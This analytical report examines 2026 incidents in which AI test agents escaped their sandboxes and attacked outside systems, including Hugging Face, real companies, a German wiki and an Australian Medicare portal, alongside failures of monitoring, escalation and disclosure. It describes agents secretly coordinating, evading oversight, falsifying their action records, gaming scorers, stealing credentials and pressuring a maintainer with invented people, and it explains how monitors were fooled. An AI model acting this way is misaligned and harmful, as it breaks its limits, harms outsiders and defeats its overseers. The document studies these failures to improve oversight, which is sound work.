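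Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, expects agents to handle many incidents successfully but worries about the one they can't. Tane assumes that an agent in difficulty will call a person, but Hochstein thinks it may keep trying and make the problem worse. Knight's staff also made their fault worse, but they knew what they had changed. People who joined late, after agents had tried, would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done to it, possibly while the agents were still at work.

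His objection is mainly to agents that carry out repairs, since a model that only sorts alerts cannot damage the system directly. It can still do harm by leaving out an alert, and people who would complain about a false alarm can't complain about an alert they never saw. A model that monitors models like itself may also share their mistakes or, in the worst case, cover for them. OpenAI partly addresses this by using several models for the same run. The company regards collusion between models as a risk to watch for and measure, but most of the misbehaviour it has seen comes from models fixating on finishing the task. OpenAI also reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, so the problem may grow.

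People can check a sample of what the AI discards, but a sample is a weak test for rare events. In the example, the second model discards about 951 alerts, including roughly one real case. Someone who reads 50 of them has about a 5% chance of finding it. Planting known bad runs is a better way to measure how many real cases the model misses, because the company knows how many it planted.

A sensible division of work would have the AI rank the alerts and assemble the evidence, but send a few kinds of event to a person regardless of the AI's assessment. These should include changes to the monitoring itself, which are probably rare enough for people to read every one. An ordinary program can detect many of these changes by comparing today's settings with yesterday's.

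## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026: a warning in May that did not reach the July responders

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July. Some of its staff had noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages without permission, and others had noticed it in June, but nobody who knew halted the tests.

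### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the fullest account of what the staff knew. The agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. They installed software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. OpenAI intended agents on separate tasks to work alone, but they all shared this store.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

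At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whether the team told anyone. The team may have reported this and got no response, or it may have thought the notes were harmless. OpenAI trains its agents to exchange messages through an approved tool, so communication between agents would not have looked alarming in itself.

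On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network traffic. The responders on call traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

This was two weeks before the attack. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so signs of an attack were roughly what the responders would have expected. The operators at Moerdijk made a similar mistake when they assumed that alarms during a restart were normal.

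Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory. The next day, responders opened a security incident, found that an intruder had gained administrator rights over the service, and took it offline. According to OpenAI, the response's leaders did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

In an earlier account, reporting on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, Fortune (2026) wrote that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. OpenAI's later summary instead describes the loss of the message board as a side effect of rebuilding Artifactory. Both accounts could be true if some staff knew about the messages and their leaders did not.

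### Why the July repair did not last

OpenAI had a rebuilt Artifactory online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. It removed a login that the agents had shared, blocked the route by which they had gained administrator rights, and restricted the requests they could send. It also reported the flaw to the company that makes Artifactory. The security tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and had a new message board by 16:01 that day.

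OpenAI had repaired a piece of software, but the reasons for the agents' behaviour remained. They still had tasks that no model had solved and still shared Artifactory. OpenAI had also trained the model behind most of the later attack during the weeks when the first message board and the internet access existed. It later searched the records of that training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for working around missing tools, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. Rebuilding a server does not undo that training, and an agent, unlike Knight's router, can look for another route when one is closed.

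The July leaders knew that an intruder had taken control of Artifactory. If they had also known about the message board, the two facts together would have pointed to a group of agents that could share methods and take over the service they all used. That would have been a much stronger reason to keep the tests closed than either fact alone. The leaders still might not have kept them closed, since the responders who traced the June alert knew about the board and let the test continue.

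Ranjit Singh, who wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* with Passi, similarly argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026) that each group saw a different kind of problem. A researcher reading a transcript would see odd behaviour, a security tool would register suspicious traffic, and the people running Artifactory would see a failing service. Each view suggested a different remedy, and nobody combined the views into a judgement about the test as a whole.

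Singh also compares the restart to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Vaughan described a "normalization of deviance", in which people repeatedly judged technical problems manageable, and each decision to proceed made the next one easier. Singh worries that people can come to treat a repaired service as reason enough to carry on. The comparison is imperfect, because the July leaders had never heard of the message board and so could not have grown used to it.

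There may also have been pressure to hurry. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees e-mailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. If this is accurate, one warning did reach people with the authority to act, and they decided not to act.

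### How OpenAI found out

METR, investigating with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

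OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face while responding to a separate break-in, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this break-in played no part in the attack. Its security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

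If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, Hugging Face might have made the connection first, because its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another version.

| When | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did | Link that broke |
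|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access | Unknown | Delivery: the July leaders did not hear of it |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to the message board | Advised that the test could continue | Decision |
| 5 to 7 July | Incident leaders knew of the break-in to Artifactory but not of the message board | Repaired the service and restarted the tests | Understanding |
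| 11 to 13 July | Nobody knew of the attack | Nothing | Detection |
| 19 to 20 July | Responders traced a new alert to ExploitGym, then to Hugging Face | Began stopping the runs after five and a half hours | None, but the attack was over |

Recordkeeping largely worked throughout. OpenAI had the agents' messages and most of their written reasoning, and could later reconstruct much of what happened.

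### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company had focused its monitoring on its coding agents, although it also monitored many training runs. For the security tests, it had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. That is a fair reason to switch off anything that interferes with an agent, but not a monitor that only reads the agent's work and alerts people.

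OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have noticed the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would have had plenty to find. However, METR found that many of the agents were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsified passages.

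The evidence for the claim is still thin. OpenAI tested its own system on an incident whose outcome it knew. During the investigation, it had also made the monitor better at finding these particular kinds of behaviour, and it does not say how much the result depends on those improvements. The monitor may do worse on incidents its developers have not studied.

OpenAI also gives no figure for false alarms. They could be especially common in a test like ExploitGym, where the monitor has to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. A more convincing trial would mix incidents that the monitor's developers had never seen with ordinary runs of the same test, and report both misses and false alarms.

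Even if the current system had paged people perfectly, preventing the attack would have depended on what they did next. The alert of 27 June gave OpenAI two weeks to act, far more than the extra day it now claims, and the test still continued.

### New rules for stopping and restarting

OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings contributed to the incident. In its summary, it writes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report from the same day it writes "could" instead of "should".

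The company is adding rules on misalignment to its existing plan for safety incidents. These will list the behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and set out how staff should respond at each level of severity and which teams must take part. A team that saw what the May team saw would then have to report it, even if it thought the messages harmless. The main advantage of a written trigger is that it does not rely on the judgement of the people who first notice something odd, who often cannot tell how much it matters.

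OpenAI also promises to clarify who has the authority to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart, but it has not published who will hold these powers.

The choice matters most for restarts. Singh wants a safety team to review the findings of both researchers and security staff before work resumes. The team should be able to demand changes beyond the repaired service, and to refuse a restart if there is too little evidence that the safeguards will hold. He also wants the company to record its reasons so others can examine them later. If the people waiting for the test results also approve the restart, they have an obvious reason to accept a quick repair.

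For urgent cases, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, who may end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, responders who are unsure about an alert must pause the test, whereas previously they could let it continue. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so under this rule its responders could not have dismissed it as false and would have had to pause the test.

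The rule would also have helped on 19 July. If notification and assessment had each taken the full half hour, the pause would have come at 13:03. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Both examples assume that the alert would have counted as one of the most severe. That is uncertain, because OpenAI disclosed two cases in October in which agents had weakened its monitoring, and neither had received the top priority.

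### Automatic shutdown and false stops

Because a person can still sleep through a page, OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. It is also developing tools that let responders halt every run of a certain test or type of agent at once. Its long-term aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

Whether to stop without asking anyone depends on how likely an alert is to be real, and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, H the harm that an immediate stop would prevent compared with waiting for a person, and C the cost of stopping harmless work. An automatic stop is worthwhile on average when

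p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, when p > C ÷ (C + H).

Suppose a needless stop wastes $20,000 of computing and staff time. If waiting for a person could allow $2 million of damage, stopping automatically is worthwhile once the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 1%. If waiting would allow only $5,000 of damage, that chance must exceed 80%. A company can therefore accept many false stops for the most serious events but should leave minor events to people.

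Pausing a run so that staff can resume it later makes C smaller. But false stops also do harm that is hard to put in dollars. Researchers who keep losing a night's work will press for looser settings, much as hospital staff turn down alarms that sound too often. A sudden halt can also do damage itself, as in the Flash Crash. Internal security tests are a good place to start using automatic stops, because outsiders don't depend on them and an interruption mostly just wastes time.

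In July, a person who followed the 30-minute rule from the start would have had time to prevent the attack. About two and a half days passed between the new message board and the first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's systems. Once the agents could run code there, they needed almost 13 hours to gain administrative access across several groups of servers. The case for automatic shutdown rests less on the speed of this attack than on alerts that nobody answers and the likelihood that later agents will work faster.

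Automatic shutdown also requires a control that agents cannot reach, so the theft of the monitoring tool's credentials is worrying. Automatic shutdown would not have corrected OpenAI's mistake on 7 July, when the company restarted tests it had already interrupted.

### The models or the company?

News coverage often described the agents as "going rogue". Singh objects that this description treats their autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions they worked in. OpenAI had trained them to persist, given them wide freedom in how they pursued tasks, and continued the tests after several warnings. In his view, a company has to maintain the limits on its agents even when it could not have foreseen a particular action.

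OpenAI puts more weight on the models' behaviour, citing cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events. But it also names missing safeguards and a poor response as contributing causes, so the two sides agree on most of the facts.

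Some evidence favours Singh. The models behaved much better with ChatGPT's instructions and software, which suggests that the conditions mattered a great deal. Other evidence points to a problem wider than one company's arrangements. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, by May, METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These incidents also make it harder to regard the July attack as an outlier.

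Training blurs the distinction, since a model's tendencies partly result from what its developer rewarded. The disagreement is mostly about the remedy. People who see the models as the problem will naturally want to train them differently, and may pay less attention to the decisions made in May, June and July. Better training is worthwhile, but OpenAI could have stopped the tests in June without knowing why the agents behaved as they did.

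### What the outside investigators were not asked

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their written account, but had agreed to let them describe the scope and terms of their work.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the late May sighting and the 19 July alert. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The June alert and the July restart fell within the period, but the seven agreed questions were about the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and the influence of the test itself. None was about OpenAI's staff. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers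 about the agents and the data.

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and its planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI had also hired the security company CrowdStrike, but OpenAI (2026) described CrowdStrike's job as checking OpenAI's understanding of what the models did and whom they affected. The history of who knew what and the claim about the extra day's warning are therefore OpenAI's own account.

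METR had called for a broader investigation in July. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent investigators to run the models involved and to examine which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction. Singh argues that evaluators need a remit that covers company decisions and need to keep their access after an unwelcome finding.

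That access soon became part of a dispute. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that, by his account, the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information and that it remains committed to outside evaluators. The public evidence does not settle who is right.

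In an open letter, the three warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, the new escalation rules may not be enough, because they still depend on employees being willing to report anything odd they see.

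## Security tests run with outside evaluators: limits that nobody had confirmed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three cases of its models breaking into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and let the tests continue. Nobody at Anthropic had been looking for such incidents, because the models were supposed to be offline.

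### Offline in the prompt, online in fact

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several AI developers, built the networks. Anthropic's prompt did not limit where its Claude models could look for the flag. It told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026).

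In one exercise, the fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 came across the real company's website and attacked it in four runs, downloading user records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

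Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes internet access as "unintentionally made available". Neither account explains who was responsible for closing the connection or for checking that it was closed. Irregular does say that it sets up its tests in different ways, and that some need internet access to be realistic because real attackers use it. One company could easily have assumed that a test was offline while the other left it online. Nobody checked Anthropic's written description of the network against the network Irregular had built.

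The matching name was a separate mistake. Irregular normally checks that its fictional companies do not share a name with a real company or website, but it missed this match because the site was little known.

### One contractor, several customers

Other Irregular customers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Meta confirmed in early August that Irregular was involved in an incident with one of Meta's models, according to The Record. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* quotes a spokesperson calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". It also notes that Irregular's website lists Google as a customer, though this does not by itself show that a Google model attacked anyone.

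| Test | When it happened | When the developer or tester learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 10 September |
| Anthropic, three other models | From April | 23 to 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI models tested by Irregular | Unclear | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta model tested by Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | Early August |
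| UK AI Security Institute | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's cases stem from a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. That explains why similar incidents appeared at competing companies at about the same time. A shared contractor is a single cause behind several failures, like the one engineer who serves two oversight loops, but it can also pass a warning between companies. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

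Irregular says the issue came from a single test scenario. That fits the attacks on the site with the matching name, but Anthropic's other incidents happened in different exercises, so the open connection affected more than one exercise. Outsiders cannot easily check Irregular's account. A critic quoted by The Record complained that the account gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the fixes.

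### Why no alert fired

Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as OpenAI did in its own tests. Anthropic had improved its monitoring of other work that spring, but it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company generally ran automated reviews of only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished.

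Anthropic eventually identified seven runs in which a model had attacked outsiders. If a reviewer picks 1% of all runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the seven is

1 − 0.99^7 ≈ 7%

Even a 10% sample would include one only about half the time. Anthropic has not published the size of its samples.

A reviewer who opened the right transcript might still have missed the attack. Irregular points out that agents in hacking tests are supposed to hack, so ordinary monitoring tools flag most of their assigned work. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company at action 1,816 of 2,074. Irregular also typically had to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours, and the runs that went wrong each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

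Telling a permitted attack from a forbidden one takes expertise, but network logs should have been easier to read, because a machine that is supposed to be offline should have no internet traffic at all. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected these logs, who was responsible for reviewing them, and whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July. He wrote that Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed the last question. Anthropic says neither company knew of the open connection until its July review.

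Anthropic received no outside warning either. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, but Anthropic did not learn of the incident from the removal.

In the January case, the agent accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and used a command to abort. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The agent then looked for another way to finish and broke into an outside party's machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. The log recorded all eight attempts, but nobody read them for about seven months.

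### Searching the old logs

Anthropic's first review looked for tests with unknown internet connections, but it covered only the 141,006 runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. An AI-run search helped find these runs but missed a set of transcripts from other tests that had also been online, including the January case. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while gathering records for METR.

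For its second review, Anthropic made fewer assumptions and searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to read. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

At 20 minutes each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 1,500 years of full-time work, so people could not have reviewed them alone. But an AI reviewer can make the same false assumption as the agent it is checking. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

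However, hiding the reasoning from the monitor could cause it to miss some attacks. The monitor caught the unreleased model's attack mainly because that model wrote about the harm it had done. A careful reviewer would run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

METR is now investigating all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks instead of six days, can be extended, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

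### Did the agents believe they were in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had treated the models' statements that they were in a simulation as evidence of their beliefs. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

Its later experiments gave it reason to doubt Mythos 5 in particular. Researchers took the outputs the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of it, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases. In reruns from two points in the transcript, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so, but did not significantly change what it did. Adding a line that said the host was on the public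 internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. In reruns, it acted against the site about 69% of the time. The rate fell to about 23% when the site displayed a notice prohibiting access, and to zero when the operator prohibited it.

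Anthropic now describes the models' behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. These views are compatible, because the open connection gave the models the opportunity and a more cautious model would have stopped sooner.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools, but it misjudged what they would do with the connection.

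Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The models' rates are hard to compare because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

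That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The agents' instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. According to OpenAI, the instructions did not cover how the agents could use the open internet. AISI lists this omission among the causes, and says instructions on internet use had not clearly been necessary before. It also cites the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, and the lack of monitoring designed for the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. AISI does not think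 this fully explains the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network at all, but not that the agents then attacked real targets. AISI replies that such arrangements were common practice, which explains its decision but also suggests that other testers were taking the same risk.

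AISI found out much sooner than Anthropic, partly by luck. On 28 July its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on the site that hosted the software project. If it had used an ordinary connection, the test might have continued longer. The team began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and stopped every run within an hour. AISI controlled both the agents and the machines, so it did not need to ask a contractor to act.

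### Checks before, during and after a test

The simplest remedy is a written agreement between both organisations on what each test allows. Irregular plans to document the setup and assumptions of each exercise with its customers. Anthropic now asks its partners to state the permitted targets, actions and network limits in every prompt, and to phrase the limits as instructions instead of facts. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, but the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and the agent may then draw the wrong conclusion about everything it finds.

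Some evidence suggests that clear rules help. In a later Anthropic test, in which routine tasks tempted models to use resources outside their limits, stating the rules reduced attempts to cross those limits (Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026)). But instructions become less effective after a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its limits just before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Agreeing on the rules also takes staff time, which is scarce when results are due in two or three days.

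Even with a written agreement, someone still has to check the network. Before the test starts, they can try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine. This takes seconds and would probably have revealed the connection in the Opus 4.7 exercise. It might have missed the one Mythos 5 used, because that model reached the internet with credentials it found during the task. Anthropic therefore also wants partners to have the model look for a way out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This search takes far more work than the basic check. The evaluator has to repeat at least the basic check before each evaluation, since settings change.

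Cutting off internet access altogether is safer, and Semafor reports that Irregular has done so for the models it tests. But this makes the tests less realistic, because an agent that cannot download tools may look less dangerous than it would be if an attacker used it. AISI is trying to keep some realism by allowing only the connections a test needs.

Evaluators can detect when an agent has gone outside its limits by planting markers, which are files or logins that no permitted solution would lead to and that raise an alert when used. Because any use of a marker is forbidden, this avoids Irregular's problem of finding one forbidden attack among thousands of permitted ones. Markers are easy to set up, but they catch only agents that touch them, and an agent that goes onto the open internet may never do so. An agent that recognises a marker as a trap also has good reason to believe that everything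 around it is staged.

Someone must still be able to stop the run when an alert arrives. The developer may control the model while the contractor controls the machines, so the two should name one person in advance and give that person the means to shut off either. Covering a 72-hour test takes nine eight-hour shifts. Anthropic also asks partners to use a monitor that ends the exercise automatically and alerts a human. The monitor must be configured with the limits of the particular test, or it will keep ending legitimate runs.

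Routine review of old logs can limit how long an attack stays hidden, though it cannot prevent one. If Anthropic had searched its test logs for outside addresses every month, it could have found the January break-in by February. It first searched them after another company's disclosure. AISI is now auditing its past tests too, and METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. The expense is mostly computing, plus storing and protecting records that may contain stolen data.

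The largest loss so far has been testing time. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July and had resumed the external ones by 31 August, after introducing the new rules. Companies use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so a long pause is safe only if the company also delays the release.

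## The wiki pages and the Medicare portal: affected outsiders who were told late

The organisations that AI agents broke into during these tests took no part in the tests, could not stop the agents, and often did not know the agents had been there. The company that runs an agent can stop it but may not see what it does to someone else's website, so each side depends on the other for information. In two OpenAI cases from mid-2026, involving a German wiki and an Australian health statistics portal, that information took months to arrive.

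### The German wiki

DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years before OpenAI's agents first managed to write to it on 24 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Willison notes that agents had left test edits on another wiki on 11 May. The agents were doing timed web-search tasks and used the pages to swap answers. They made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher".

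According to Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki*, the wiki's moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June. By 16 June the agents were making thousands of edits a week, and the moderator was spending part of every evening deleting pages one by one. On 19 June the agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and created backup pages with names beginning "ZZZ". The moderator was then deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400, so the backlog grew by about three days' work each day.

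On 21 June, someone on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki the way a person would. The agents stopped editing the next day. The timing suggests that OpenAI found the activity and cut it off, although the company did not answer Reuters' questions about what it had known, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). If so, OpenAI's own oversight loop had worked. But the moderator spent another five weeks deleting pages, and the whole cleanup took tens of hours.

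Researchers led by Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, found the posts in late August and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day, 76 days after the first visit from its network.

### A research question or an incident?

OpenAI explained its silence in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE: "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question." It had published such findings in research and in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. By contrast, OpenAI handled the July attack on Hugging Face through its process for security incidents and disclosed it one day after discovering it.

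The classification determines who hears about a case and what they do with it. A security incident normally goes to on-call staff, who have to contain it and find out whom it affected. A research finding goes to people who want to know why a model behaved as it did and how often. They have no particular reason to hurry, and nobody is responsible for contacting the website's owner. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI often waited until it had several examples for one report, or added them to the next model's system card, so a case could stay with researchers even when they understood it well.

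There are good reasons to treat most misalignment as research. An agent that exaggerates its success on an internal task may interest researchers, but no outsider needs to be told. OpenAI also considered the wiki posts similar to behaviour it had already described in its publications. But whether behaviour is new matters mainly to researchers, and the moderator had to delete the same number of pages either way.

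Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, described the wiki activity as a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that label, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into the EU's reporting categories.

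A more useful question would be whether the agent entered, changed or disrupted something that belongs to someone else. Any employee could answer that without knowing why the agent did it. If it did, one team can contact the owner while another studies the cause.

The research label may also have kept information from reaching OpenAI's own staff. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack and kept it out of the investigation by METR and Redwood. OpenAI says the two incidents were unrelated. The period it set for the investigators began on 26 June, four days after the wiki edits stopped.

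OpenAI has a point about the cause, since the agents on the wiki were doing harmless searches and apparently ran on a different model. But on 27 June its responders had to judge how much an internal message board mattered, and it would have helped them to know that other agents had just filled a stranger's website with messages.

### The Medicare portal

While the moderator was deleting pages in Germany, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the breach almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from nearly 100 pages of e-mails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

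| Event | Date and time in eastern Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke into the portal | 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | – |
| OpenAI's security team had documented the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia's staff saw the e-mail | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 35.5 hours |
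| They confirmed the flaw in the portal | 15 September | 4 days |
| The Prime Minister's office heard about it | About 19 September | About 4 days |

Most accounts say OpenAI's e-mail came 84 days after the agent broke in, because they count from 18 June, the date in the United States at the time. The delay was 83 days when both events are dated in the same time zone.

Detection took up the largest part of the delay. OpenAI found the case only after the Hugging Face attack, when it searched the records of billions of past runs. Better monitoring could have shortened that stage, but not the 29 days or more that passed after OpenAI's security team recorded the incident.

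OpenAI then sent its e-mail to an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia checks this inbox in a "daily sweep", but nobody noticed the message on the first day. The agency also has a security centre that operates 24 hours a day and could presumably have responded to a phone call that night.

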